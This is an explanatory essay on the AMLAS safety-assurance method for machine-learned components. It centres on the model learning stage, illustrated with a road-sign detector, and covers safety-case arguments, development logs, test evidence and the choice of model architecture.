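# Assuring the model learning stage in AMLAS

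## The safety case for a learned component

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe enough to use in a particular system, such as a car or a medical device. Six researchers at the University of York wrote it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method in six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) restates it for a journal with a worked example from driving.

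Engineers who follow AMLAS produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Safety cases are older than modern machine learning, and standards and regulations already require them for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control. The argument starts from a claim, which is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector finds stop signs in fog". A strategy is the reasoning that connects a claim to the smaller claims that support it. Evidence, usually a test result or a document, supports the lowest-level claims.

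### Why nobody can check the model line by line

Paterson and colleagues use a road-sign detector in a self-driving car as their example. A camera sends the detector a stream of frames. In each frame, the detector draws a box around every object it finds and labels the box, for example "stop sign". Other software collects these results, estimates where the objects are and decides whether to brake.

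A reviewer of conventional braking software can take a written requirement, find the code that implements it and judge whether it does so correctly. This is not possible for the detector, because no programmer wrote down which arrangements of pixels make a stop sign, and probably no programmer could. Instead, the developers gathered labelled photographs, which took the place of a detailed specification, and a training program adjusted the numbers inside the model until its output roughly matched the labels. A reviewer of the finished model sees a very long list of numbers and cannot identify the ones that implement "stop signs in fog".

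Testing every possible input is also infeasible. One high-definition frame contains more than six million values, and rain, glare, dirt and overhanging branches can occur in any combination. Developers also face a difficulty before testing, because they have to spell out things a human driver already knows. A driver told to obey stop signs knows that a faded sign counts and a picture of a sign on a billboard does not. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a component to do and the explicit requirements against which developers build and test it. They doubt that anyone can write a complete set of requirements for an open road.

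### How training produces a model

The detector is trained by supervised learning, which means it learns from examples labelled with the correct answers. The training set is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y is its label, here a set of boxes and class names. An unknown function f maps images to their correct labels, and training searches for a function h that approximates f.

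The numbers inside h are its weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and the training program changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. Before training starts, the developers have to set other numbers, called hyperparameters, either by hand or with a search program. Examples include the size of each step (the learning rate) and the number of layers in the network.

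A low loss on the training images proves little, because a large enough model can overfit, fitting those images almost perfectly but failing on new ones. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model trained on real and simulated scenes to tell hazardous situations from safe ones. The real scenes contain sensor noise, and the simulated ones contain small simulator artefacts. An overfitted model draws an overly complicated boundary between "hazardous" and "safe" that follows the noise and artefacts, and misses the features that make a scene dangerous.

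Developers guard against overfitting by keeping some images out of training and measuring the model's performance on them as training proceeds, which is called validation. If the loss on the training images keeps falling while the loss on the validation images rises, the model has begun to overfit, and the developers can stop training (early stopping). They can also add a penalty for complexity to the loss, which pushes training towards simpler models (regularisation). Developers also use the validation images to compare hyperparameters. If they try two hundred settings and keep the best one, they have partly fitted their choice to those images, so the model's validation score overstates how well it performs on new ones.

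### Who may see which data

AMLAS therefore divides the data into three sets. Developers may use the development data, which covers the training and validation images, however they like. They also hold the internal test data, but they must use it only to test candidate models, the trained models from which they will choose one. They can still learn from the results. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, developers review the images a model got wrong, find that bright sunlight causes a large share of the failures, and collect more sunny images.

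Verification data is for an independent team, and the developers never see it. The people who collect it are trying to make the model fail. For the road-sign detector, they might look for an obscured sign in fog and low light, a combination that is realistic but rare enough to be missing from the development data. Hawkins and colleagues justify hiding the data on the grounds that developers who know a particular failing image can always find a model that handles it, and the new model may still fail on every other image of the same kind. The two groups need stricter separation for more critical components, where the verification engineers may need to work in another team or organisation.

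### From a hazard to a number

In AMLAS, the standard for all this testing comes from the hazards of the whole system. If the detector misses a stop sign, for example, the car may enter a junction at speed. Safety engineers first decide how many missed signs per thousand miles they could accept, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide that number by the number of stop signs a car meets in a thousand miles to get a tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the engineers work out how many of those frames the detector must find it in. They use the car's speed and its braking on a bad road surface to calculate how far away detection has to begin.

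Paterson and colleagues derive three safety requirements in this way. When a stop sign on the car's path is within 80 metres, the detector must find it in 95% of frames. It must report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, because needless braking causes rear-end collisions. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The figures are illustrative and don't come from a real car.

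The first requirement doesn't specify how the missed frames may be distributed. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 80 metres in about six seconds. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records about 180 frames in that time, so a 5% allowance permits nine missed frames. Nine scattered misses would hardly matter, but if a tester pools the frames from twenty signs, the same 5% could be one sign that the detector missed completely.

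The three requirements are not written in terms of machine learning, so the next step turns them into ML safety requirements, which are measurable demands on the model's performance or robustness. For performance, Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90 on stop signs. To compute it, a tester takes each box from the detector and the true box, and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. A box with enough overlap counts as correct. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it found. Average precision summarises the trade-off between them as a number between 0 and 1. For robustness, the model must meet the same 0.90 minimum across 1,728 combinations of set levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

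Much can go wrong in this translation, because mean average precision depends on how well predicted boxes overlap the true ones, while braking distance is measured in metres. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers must justify the threshold, and they propose to show that boxes poor enough to break the 0.90 limit also break the 1.2-metre limit. That would show only that the threshold is no stricter than necessary, whereas safety depends on the converse, that any detector which misplaces signs by more than 1.2 metres also fails the 0.90 test. Paterson and colleagues list the definition of precise metrics for ML safety requirements among the open questions, and any error in the threshold carries through to every later stage.

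### The six stages

The work on hazards and numbers fills the first two stages of AMLAS. The whole sequence runs as follows.

1. Safety assurance scoping. Safety engineers describe the system, its environment and the role of the component, and decide which system safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Requirements assurance. Engineers and developers turn these into ML safety requirements, and check by expert review or simulation that the translation keeps the original intent.
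3. Data management. The team states what the data must be like (relevant, complete, accurate and balanced), produces the three data sets and checks them.
4. Model learning. The developers train candidate models, test them on the internal test data, select one and record their reasons in a development log.
5. Model verification. An independent team tests the selected model on the verification data, and may add a mathematical proof of some property.
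6. Model deployment. Engineers install the model in the real system, test it again there and monitor whether the assumptions behind it still hold in use.

The order is not strict. A failure in verification can send the team back to collect more data or even to rewrite a requirement.

AMLAS is designed for offline supervised learning, in which training on labelled data ends before the component goes into service. Its developers thought in 2021 that parts of it might also be useful for other kinds of machine learning, and Paterson and colleagues count among its applications the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to recommend doses for patients with sepsis. But *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) proposes a separate version, AMLAS-RL, arguing that the original does not directly apply to such systems. Generative models, such as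 the large language models behind chatbots, are also outside the scope of AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues say in a footnote that they are concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers.

AMLAS also covers only the learned component. For the whole car, the York group has companion guidance, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader argument for whole AI systems.

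### Writing the argument down

Each stage ends with a piece of argument, which the engineers draw as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The notation began at York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community interest company, now defines it in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Readers need only a handful of its symbols to follow an AMLAS argument.

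| Element | Symbol | What it holds | Example for the road-sign detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (G) | Rectangle | A claim | The model satisfies the ML safety requirements |
| Strategy (S) | Parallelogram | The reasoning from a goal to its sub-goals | Argue over each type of requirement in turn |
| Solution (Sn) | Circle | A reference to evidence | The internal test results |
| Context (C) | Box with rounded ends | Information that fixes the scope of a claim | The description of the roads on which the car will drive |
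| Assumption (A) | Oval marked A | A statement left without support on purpose | The hazard analysis found the right safety requirements |
| Justification (J) | Oval marked J | A reason for a choice | Why these internal tests are enough |
| Assurance claim point | Small black square | The place where a confidence argument attaches | Why anyone should trust the way the team trained the model |

In AMLAS, the first digit of a label gives the stage, so G4.1 is the top goal of the model learning stage. AMLAS provides a ready-made diagram for every stage, called an argument pattern, with blanks in curly brackets for project details. An arrow from a goal to its sub-goals represents only the assertion that the sub-goals, if true, are enough to establish the goal. SCSC warns that using the notation does not establish that the argument is true, and a team can fill in every blank and still have a poor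 case.

The black square, an assurance claim point, matters most for model learning. Goal G2.2 claims that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements, and verification in stage 5 directly supports this claim. The learning argument, headed by G4.1, joins from the side at the assurance claim point. It is a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust a step or a piece of evidence and stays separate from the argument that the system is safe. Hawkins and colleagues compare this arrangement to ordinary software, where engineers want assurance about the development process as well as test results.

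Two kinds of evidence support G2.2. Process evidence concerns how the model was made, such as a development log entry recording that the developers stopped training once the loss had settled for ten iterations, to avoid overfitting. Product evidence concerns the finished model, such as a test in which the detector's mean average precision drops below 0.90 once simulated fog exceeds a certain density. The fog test shows how this detector behaves, at least on the test images, whereas the log entry shows that the developers took a sensible precaution but not whether it worked.

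On its web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy promises assurance that a system with machine learning "will perform safely and as expected". Most of the learning argument is process evidence, which describes how the model was made. Engineers have long disagreed about how well such evidence supports a claim that the model is safe. Developers sometimes produce a bad detector despite working carefully, or a good one by luck.

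## What the model learning stage asks for

In Stage 4 of AMLAS, the developers start with the ML safety requirements from Stage 2, the development data and internal test data from Stage 3, and a blank argument pattern. By the end of the stage, they must produce a selected model, its results on the internal test data, the development log and the completed learning argument.

Hawkins and colleagues divide the model learning stage (Stage 4) into three activities, numbered 10 to 12 because the numbering runs through all six stages. They use "shall" for requirements, and include notes and examples only to clarify. The following separates the requirements in Stage 4 from the clarifications.

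| Activity | Required ("shall") | Optional (notes, examples and other advice) |
|---|---|---|
| 10. Create the model | Use the development data to build a model that meets the ML safety requirements. Record why this form of model is suitable. Record and justify all key decisions, including the choice of software tools, and their effect on performance or robustness. | Guard against overfitting with cross-validation, leave-one-out or early stopping. Weigh performance against robustness and the cost of hardware. |
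| 11. Test the model | Test every candidate on internal test data that played no part in creating it. Use measures that suit the requirements. Document the results and whether they are sufficient. Select the candidate that best meets the requirements. Return to Stage 2 or 3 if no model passes. | Look for a pattern in the images that the model got wrong. Compare the model with human experts. |
| 12. Build the argument | Nothing | Fill in the pattern from the model, the test data, the test results and the log. |

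Most of the required items concern testing and record-keeping, while nearly all the advice on how to train a good model is optional. Activity 12 contains no "shall". The descriptions of its claims use "must" and "should", and the guidance has no definition of either word. The argument can't be intended as optional, because building it is one of the stage's three objectives, but a strict reader could conclude from this wording that it is.

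### Activity 10: create the model

Developers must first choose the form of model that is most effective at satisfying the ML safety requirements, and they may rely on expert knowledge and past experience to pick it. Nobody can try every form, so in practice a team can show only that its choice was reasonable. The guidance gives the example of decision trees, which suit some medical predictions because there are few variables and clinicians can follow how the model reached its answer. Its other example is deep neural networks, which suit video because they can extract features from images.

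The developers then vary the hyperparameters and train many candidate models. The notes on this step are mainly about overfitting, and suggest remedies such as cross-validation. In cross-validation, developers split the data into several parts, train on all but one, validate on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been used for validation. Leave-one-out is the same procedure with a single example left out each time. A team that used neither method, nor early stopping, would still comply with Activity 10 if it explained its reasons in the log. Activity 10 can leave this choice to developers because training techniques change quickly, and the internal test should expose a badly overfitted model whatever they did to prevent it.

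The log is compulsory, and developers must record in it how their decisions affect the model's performance or robustness. This is hard to do. To know how early stopping affected a road-sign detector, for example, they would have to train the detector with and without it and compare the two. Of the guidance's three sample entries, only one describes an effect. In that entry, the developers set a threshold so that the number of false positives in the development data stayed below a stated limit. The other two give only the purpose of a decision, which is to avoid overfitting by stopping training early in one and to keep the model simple by penalising the number of neurons in the other.

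Another weakness of the sample early-stopping entry is that the developers don't specify which images the loss comes from. They stop training once the loss has settled, but Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) explain in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that the signal to stop should come from the validation images. If the loss comes from the training images, a constant loss means only that the model has stopped improving on them, and by then it may already have overfitted. A reviewer would need this detail to judge whether the precaution made sense.

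### Activity 11: test the candidates, choose one or go back

Developers must test every candidate model on the internal test data. In their journal article, Paterson and colleagues describe a slightly narrower practice, in which developers run this test on a candidate only once they believe it is suitable for deployment.

The measures have to fit the requirements, and a single overall score often does not. Hawkins and colleagues cite a published study of eye disease in which a model sorts patients into urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only. Labelling an urgent case "observation only" is worse than labelling a semi-urgent one that way, so counting correct answers is not enough. The study's researchers gave the same cases to eight specialists and tabulated each kind of mistake. The model labelled urgent cases as routine 13 times, compared with 20 times for the first specialist,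 but this comparison does not establish whether 13 is acceptable.

Often several candidate models pass. In another example, five models sort objects into ten classes. All five exceed the minimum accuracy for every class, but each is strongest on a different class. The developers have to choose the model that best meets the requirements as a whole, and that choice may differ between a country road and a city.

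If a candidate fails, the developers return to Activity 10 and train another. If they cannot create any model that passes, they have to revisit the data in Stage 3, the requirements in Stage 2, or both. The guidance has no rule for how many failures show that a passing model is impossible, so this is a matter of judgement. The fault is also difficult to diagnose, because a failed test of a learned model rarely indicates what to change. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the log may help, since it records what the team has already tried.

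Suppose no version of the road-sign detector reaches a mean average precision of 0.90 in heavy rain. The team could collect more images of rain, or it could return to Stage 2 and relax the requirement. The new requirement would have to pass the Stage 2 validation again, and a lower threshold should fail if the car will still drive in heavy rain. This safeguard depends on how rigorous the second validation is when the project is late and the developers already know which threshold they can reach.

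### Activity 12: the argument, claim by claim

In the last activity, the developers complete the argument pattern, which has six claims. The numbering skips G4.4 in both the 2021 guidance and the 2025 article.

| Claim | What the developers assert | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| G4.1 | The development of the model is sufficient | G4.2 and G4.3 |
| G4.2 | The selected model satisfies the ML safety requirements on the internal test data | Internal test results, with justification J4.1 |
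| G4.3 | The development approach is sufficient | G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 |
| G4.5 | The type of model is appropriate for meeting the requirements | Development log |
| G4.6 | The model parameters are appropriate for meeting the requirements | Development log |
| G4.7 | The development process is appropriate for meeting the requirements | Development log |

The top claim, G4.1, sets no fixed standard of sufficiency, so the developers argue that their work was sufficient within the constraints of the target deployment, such as cost and computing resources. They list these constraints as context. The argument for G4.1 then splits into the results of internal testing (G4.2) and how the developers built the model (G4.3).

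G4.2 is the most concrete claim. If the selected detector scores 0.92 on the internal test images against a requirement of 0.90, the performance part of G4.2 is true. In justification J4.1, the developers explain why such results indicate that the model satisfies its requirements. They might say, for example, that the test images include obscured signs and all the required levels of fog. The pattern includes no evidence for J4.1, so a reviewer has to judge it on its reasoning.

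For G4.5, developers must show that they chose a suitable type of model, given the safety requirements and other constraints. G4.6 is less clear because "parameters" could mean two things. In machine learning, the word usually means the weights that training finds, and Ashmore and colleagues use it that way in their survey. But Hawkins and colleagues write that developers must show they tuned the parameters appropriately, and in Activity 10 developers tune the hyperparameters. Reading "parameters" as hyperparameters is more workable, since nobody could justify millions of weights one at a time. G4.7 covers the remaining decisions, including the software tools, the choices made at each iteration and the model's architecture. A team that selects a neural network therefore justifies that choice under G4.5 and the arrangement of the network's layers under G4.7.

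On the diagram, G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 have separate circles of evidence, but all three circles refer to the development log. The four circles in the learning argument therefore represent only two documents, the log and the internal test results. If the log is incomplete or was written after the fact, all three claims are weaker. The developers write the log and run the internal tests, so all the evidence comes from the team whose work the argument is meant to justify.

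The two documents also differ in how easily they could count against a claim. A score of 0.85 would refute G4.2. A log is less likely to refute G4.5, because developers record their own reasons for choosing the model, and they will nearly always have some. If the log also included the measured effect of each decision, as Activity 10 requires, it could count against the claim, since some effects would be bad. This is another reason to take that requirement seriously.

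### Where the argument attaches

The learning argument is a confidence argument, so it attaches to a link between claim G2.2 and its context, while verification supports the claim directly. G2.2 has two items of context, the model and the data, and Hawkins and colleagues put an assurance claim point on the link to each. The learning argument attaches at the point for the model, and the argument from Stage 3 attaches at the point for the data.

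The technique is ten years older than AMLAS. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues complained that safety arguments had become long and rambling because engineers put in anything that might bear on safety. They proposed limiting the safety argument to claims about the system, its parts and their properties, each with a direct role in controlling a hazard. Claims about test plans, tools and other process matters would go into a separate confidence argument. Where a claim point is on a link to an item of context, the confidence argument has to show that the item is appropriate and free from flaws, which engineers often do by examining the process that produced it.

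This division limits what the learning argument can do. If the independent team finds that the detector's mean average precision falls to 0.84 in dense fog, G2.2 is false for that condition, whatever the development log contains. If the detector passes every verification test but the developers have lost the log, G2.2 still has direct support, though a reviewer has less reason to trust that the good results will carry over to untested images.

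The third objective of Stage 4 does not fit this arrangement. In it, Hawkins and colleagues ask for an argument that provides "a clear justification that the ML model meets the ML safety requirements". That claim is G2.2, whereas the top claim of the learning argument is only that development was sufficient. The nearest claim within the pattern is G4.2, which covers only the internal test data. A team that followed the objective's wording could present its careful development as direct proof that the model is safe. The structure is a better guide than the wording, because the text at G2.2 explicitly assigns the demonstration to verification.

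G4.2 fits awkwardly in a confidence argument for the opposite reason. It is a claim about how the model performs, which under the 2011 rule would normally belong in the safety argument. AMLAS probably keeps it out of that argument because the developers ran the tests themselves and used the results to choose the model, which makes the results weaker evidence than an independent team's would be.

The pattern also omits the older method's requirement to address gaps in knowledge. In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues wanted a confidence argument to give grounds for believing an assertion, identify the remaining gaps and explain why they are no cause for concern. They cared about the gaps because each one may conceal evidence against the claim. For instance, if nobody has tested the detector with a dirty lens, it may fail seriously in that condition. Under the third objective of Stage 4, developers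 are meant to explain their assumptions and uncertainties, but none of the six claims is about them. A team has to add its own claim or rely on the log to cover them.

### How earlier versions argued

York researchers had previously organised this argument around properties of the model. In their 2019 survey, Ashmore and colleagues named four that a model should have from the point of view of assurance:

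- Performant: the model does well on quantitative measures, including measures that take account of the system and its environment.
- Robust: it still performs well when the inputs differ from the training data, for example on a flooded road or after a sensor fails.
- Reusable: all or part of it can serve in another system. A network trained to recognise faces might help to detect a tired operator.
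- Interpretable: it can produce something that helps people analyse its output, such as an account of why it handed control to a human.

They matched techniques to these properties. For example, early stopping and regularisation support robustness, and combining several models supports both performance and robustness. *Sufficiency of the learning process*, practical guidance by the same authors on York's website, repeats the list.

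In 2020, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues turned the list into an argument pattern in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. They kept three of the properties and dropped reusability, which they considered less relevant to safety. Their confidence argument for the model attached at an assurance claim point, much as the AMLAS one does, but had a branch for each property. Under "performant", a team argued that the performance measures suited the requirement, that the choice of hyperparameters and the training process produced the required performance, and that the finished model met the measures. Under "robust", the team also had to claim that it had identified real-world situations to which the model was not robust.

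One example concerns scratches on a camera lens. Classification accuracy should stay at 0.98 or above when the lens has a scratch of up to one millimetre. As evidence, the developers add artificial scratches to the training images, then scratch a real lens in a laboratory and test the model on pictures taken through it. Adding the artificial scratches is process evidence, and the laboratory test is product evidence. Both appear under robustness, so a reviewer can see the precaution alongside a test of whether it worked.

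The development log also comes from this 2020 pattern. Picardi and colleagues observed that developers commonly vary model structures and hyperparameters by hand until something works, and they judged this ad hoc practice unacceptable for safety-related systems. Developers would record each change in the log, with the problem it addressed and the reason for it. This would keep the team from repeating experiments and let newcomers learn from the failed ones. The safety case could use the log as evidence that the developers had acted on the problems they found, for example by responding to overfitting with dropout, which ignores a random selection of neurons at each training step.

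In AMLAS, published in 2021, performance and robustness are no longer part of the confidence argument. They are types of ML safety requirement beneath G2.2, each with its own verification. A team includes interpretability only where it affects safety. The learning argument now has branches for decisions about model type, parameters and process. The change removed some duplication and fits the 2011 rule better, because claims about a model's properties belong in the safety argument.

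It also had drawbacks. A precaution and the test of its effect are now in different parts of the safety case, and nothing in the pattern requires a team to connect them. In AMLAS, a team could record the artificial scratches under G4.7 and the laboratory test under verification, and a reviewer would have to notice that they belong together. The learning argument also no longer includes an explicit claim about situations to which the model is not robust, or a separate assurance step. Picardi and colleagues wanted people, preferably independent of the developers, to examine the development process and its log and to use their findings as evidence, whereas Stage 4 of AMLAS uses the log itself as the evidence.

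### The road-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues continue their road-sign example through this stage but give no scores for the candidate models. The developers first choose a type of model. They pick YOLO, a widely used object detector, because others have used it successfully for perception in self-driving cars. They record the choice in the log, along with YOLO's known benefits and problems. This entry supports G4.5 more strongly the more closely the earlier uses resemble the new one.

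Training a detector from scratch takes a lot of resources, so the developers may instead start with the network structure and weights of a perception system built for a self-driving truck and continue training from there. They record their reason, which is that driving scenes look similar from both vehicles. They therefore believe that the truck's weights are close enough to the ones they need, and that starting from them will speed up training without compromising the safety requirements.

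Paterson and colleagues accept that safety will not drive every design decision, since developers also have other goals, such as models they can reuse and interpret. But they ask developers to show that these decisions do not compromise their ability to satisfy the safety requirements. This would also apply if the team chose a smaller network to make the detector run faster. The pattern lists cost and resources as context but has no claim for this demand, so the developers have to cover it elsewhere, most naturally under G4.7.

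For the truck weights, believing that the scenes are similar isn't enough. Ashmore and colleagues warned in their survey that a reused model can carry its faults into the new system, and they listed ensuring that existing models are free from faults as an open challenge. The Stage 3 data checks also miss the truck's training images, which aren't in the development, internal test or verification data. One of the guidance's sample data requirements is that the sensor's position should match the vehicle. The truck images wouldn't meet it, because a truck's camera sits higher than a car's, yet they have influenced the weights. The developers could compare their detector with one trained without the truck weights and look for conditions in which the reused weights do worse, though this would cost some of the money they had hoped to save.

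Object detectors often generalise poorly to the variety of an open road, so the developers also change the training method. They use mix-up, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and a learning-rate schedule, which alters the size of the training steps during training. In the log they justify each technique and record the observed improvement, as Activity 10 requires. Most of the 2021 sample entries lack this information. Techniques that help separately can interfere with each other, so Paterson and colleagues also ask developers who use a new combination to show that each technique still has its expected benefit.

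Training involves chance, so every run produces a different model, and developers end up with many candidates. Several satisfy the safety requirements on the internal test data. To choose among them, the developers can plot the rate of missed signs against the rate of false alarms and look for a Pareto-optimal model, meaning one that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

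The plot will usually leave more than one candidate. Suppose model A misses the sign in 4% of frames and falsely detects one in 0.3%, while model B misses it in 2% and falsely detects one in 0.8%. Both are within the limits of 5% and 1%, and neither is better on both measures. At 30 frames a second, A would produce a false detection about every 11 seconds and B about every 4. If the car brakes only after detecting a sign in several consecutive frames, most of these false detections may do no harm, and B is the better choice because it misses fewer signs. If a single frame can trigger the brakes, B is dangerous and A is only slightly less so.

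The developers therefore can't choose between A and B from the test results alone. As Paterson and colleagues note, the developers have to consider how a missed or false sign in a single frame affects the vehicle, and they need the engineers who know the rest of the car to do that. The plot also omits two requirements that G4.2 covers: the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and it must reach the required mean average precision across all the combinations of weather, light and damage. The developers need results for these too before they can make the claim. They record the reason for their final choice in the development log.

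## Choosing the type and architecture of model

Claim G4.5 is that the type of model is appropriate for meeting the ML safety requirements. Once testing is over, this claim adds to the test results only where the reasons for choosing that type are relevant to untested images. If the finished road-sign detector passes its tests, then a detector of its type can evidently meet the requirements, even without evidence from the development log.

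AMLAS puts architecture under G4.7, but Ashmore and colleagues treat type, variant and structure as one decision in their guidance on York's website. That is more practical here, because comparisons and proofs usually concern a particular architecture rather than neural networks in general.

Developers can justify their choice of model type and architecture in three ways. They can point to a similar task on which the same type of model worked. They can argue that one family of models is, on average, more robust or easier to interpret than another. Or they can rely on an architecture that guarantees some property, whatever weights training produces.

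### Precedent

The road-sign team chose YOLO because it had already been used in self-driving cars. This precedent supports the choice only if the earlier task resembles the new one in the respects that matter for safety. Someone must also have measured the earlier success against a standard at least as demanding as the new requirement.

Tasks that share a name can differ in ways that affect how well an architecture works. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector trained to find people at crossings. It reports the detector's log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over several false-alarm settings. The rate was 8% for unobscured pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Because people look smaller from further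 away, a team could truthfully report that this architecture had worked on nearby pedestrians and still be badly wrong about how it performs at 50 metres, the distance at which the car in the example has to decide whether to stop.

The paper names the architecture, a convolutional network based on SqueezeNet with a second network that proposes regions to examine, but gives no reason for choosing it. That was reasonable in a study of safety requirements, but a later team that cited the paper as a precedent would be relying on a choice the paper doesn't justify.

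The other premise, that the earlier success was real, often rests on a public benchmark. For object detection this is usually COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. According to *RF-DETR* (2025), recent specialist detectors implicitly overfit to COCO because their designers tuned the architectures and training schedules to it, and YOLOv8 generalises poorly to real-world data that differ greatly from COCO. RF-DETR is itself a rival detector, so its developers had an interest in finding fault with the others. A result in *Roboflow100-VL* (2025) is harder to dismiss because it compares two versions of the same product. YOLOv11 beats YOLOv8 on COCO, but at all three model sizes tested the two perform about equally on a more varied benchmark with half as many images and over seven times as many classes.

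When researchers across a field keep the designs with the best COCO scores, they partly fit those designs to COCO, much as a single team can fit its settings to its validation images. A team that picks the top-scoring design is therefore relying on an inflated score. Failed attempts are also less likely to be published, since teams that tried YOLO on a driving task and gave up have little reason to report it.

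A precedent is most useful when it comes with a record of failures. The road-sign team logs both the benefits and the problems of YOLO, but the problems matter more for safety. If earlier users found that the detector missed small or partly hidden objects, the verification team knows to test it on them.

### Inherited weights

A team that borrows only an architecture still determines the weights with its own data, but one that also borrows weights, as the road-sign team does from a truck's network, brings another team's data and decisions into its detector. Those decisions are recorded in the other team's development log, if one exists. If the truck's developers had left partly hidden signs unlabelled, for example, the truck's network would have learned to treat such signs as background, and further training on the car's images might not correct this. The road-sign team's log would contain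 no record of that labelling decision, so the evidence for G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 would cover only the last part of the detector's training.

Some inherited faults are deliberate, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger an attacker chose. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) showed that a backdoor in a pretrained vision model can stay dormant until another team trains the model further on clean data. Six of the seven defences tested did not reliably deal with it.

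Ordinary testing protects poorly against this because the internal test images are unlikely to contain the trigger. Records of where the weights came from are more useful here than another accuracy score. The team should know who trained the original model, on what data, and whether the file it received is the one the original developers released. If the team can't find out, the safety case should state the gap as an assumption so a reviewer can decide whether to accept it.

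### Tendency

Engineers often say that one family of models performs better than another in bad weather or other unfamiliar conditions. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this on five detectors in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained each detector on 12,424 clear daytime driving images, then tested it, without further training, on images of fog, rain, snow and night from a different dataset. The scores below are mean average precision, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by more than half.

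| Detector | Clear weather | Average in fog, rain, snow and night | Share of score kept | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.450 | 80% | 50% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.501 | 75% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.509 | 75% | 54% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.437 | 73% | 58% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.192 | 69% | 63% |

Mahin and colleagues rank the five detectors by the share of their score they keep in bad weather, which puts Faster R-CNN first. YOLO11m has the highest absolute score in those conditions, and a safety requirement usually sets an absolute minimum, such as 0.90 in every combination of weather and light. Faster R-CNN loses less partly because its score starts lower. Its confidence scores are also less trustworthy. The average gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct detections was between 0.20 and 0.28 for Faster R-CNN, and below 0.03 for every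 YOLO model. This matters if the car's software ignores detections below some confidence level.

The study can't support a general ranking of families. Mahin and colleagues trained each detector only once, and none of their four object classes is a road sign. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682). Fog does not improve a camera's images, so the two collections must differ in other ways, which may account for some of the apparent effect of weather. DETR, the study's only transformer-based detector, was already far behind in clear weather, which suggests that the shared training recipe did not suit it.

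*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) reports the opposite result. CoDETR, a later member of the DETR family, beat YOLOv8 in fog, rain and snow on campus, highway and residential roads. In highway fog, CoDETR scored 42.8 out of 100 and YOLOv8 scored 16.8, on a stricter version of the same measure. A team could therefore cite a 2026 comparison to justify either family.

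Research on image classifiers, which label a whole picture without drawing boxes, helps explain the disagreement. The main options are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and transformers, which relate every patch of it to every other through a mechanism called attention. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models with transformer backbones were generally more robust than those with convolutional ResNet backbones across driving, handheld and manufacturing images. But according to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), early claims for transformers often relied on unfair comparisons between large, heavily pretrained transformers and smaller convolutional networks.

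*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on 192,168 generated images in which one of 14 changes, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style, grows gradually stronger. Its summary score divides the rise in a model's errors by the rise for AlexNet, an old reference network, so lower is better. Among models of similar size with the same training data, a standard vision transformer scored 0.926, worse than two convolutional networks at 0.790 and 0.686. DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training recipe, scored 0.610 and beat both. Whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks therefore depends on which transformer is compared.

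Dünkel and colleagues also kept one transformer architecture fixed and changed only its pre-training. Its score ranged from 0.636 to 0.926, nearly as wide a range as across architectures. So the choice of starting weights can matter about as much as the choice of architecture, yet the AMLAS pattern has no separate claim for it. The models' rankings also changed with the kind and strength of the disturbance. On images in a painted style, the standard transformer ranked first when the disturbance was weak but fell behind when it was strong.

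Even a well-established average for a model family is weak evidence about any one model in it. Suppose that robustness scores, where higher is better, average 0.75 in family A and 0.70 in family B, and are normally distributed in each with a standard deviation of 0.08. A random model from A then scores higher than a random model from B only about two times in three. This is a sensible reason to try A first. Once the team has tested its own models from both families in rain, those results largely replace the average as evidence about performance in rain. The average is still of some use for untested conditions if the team's model is typical of its family.

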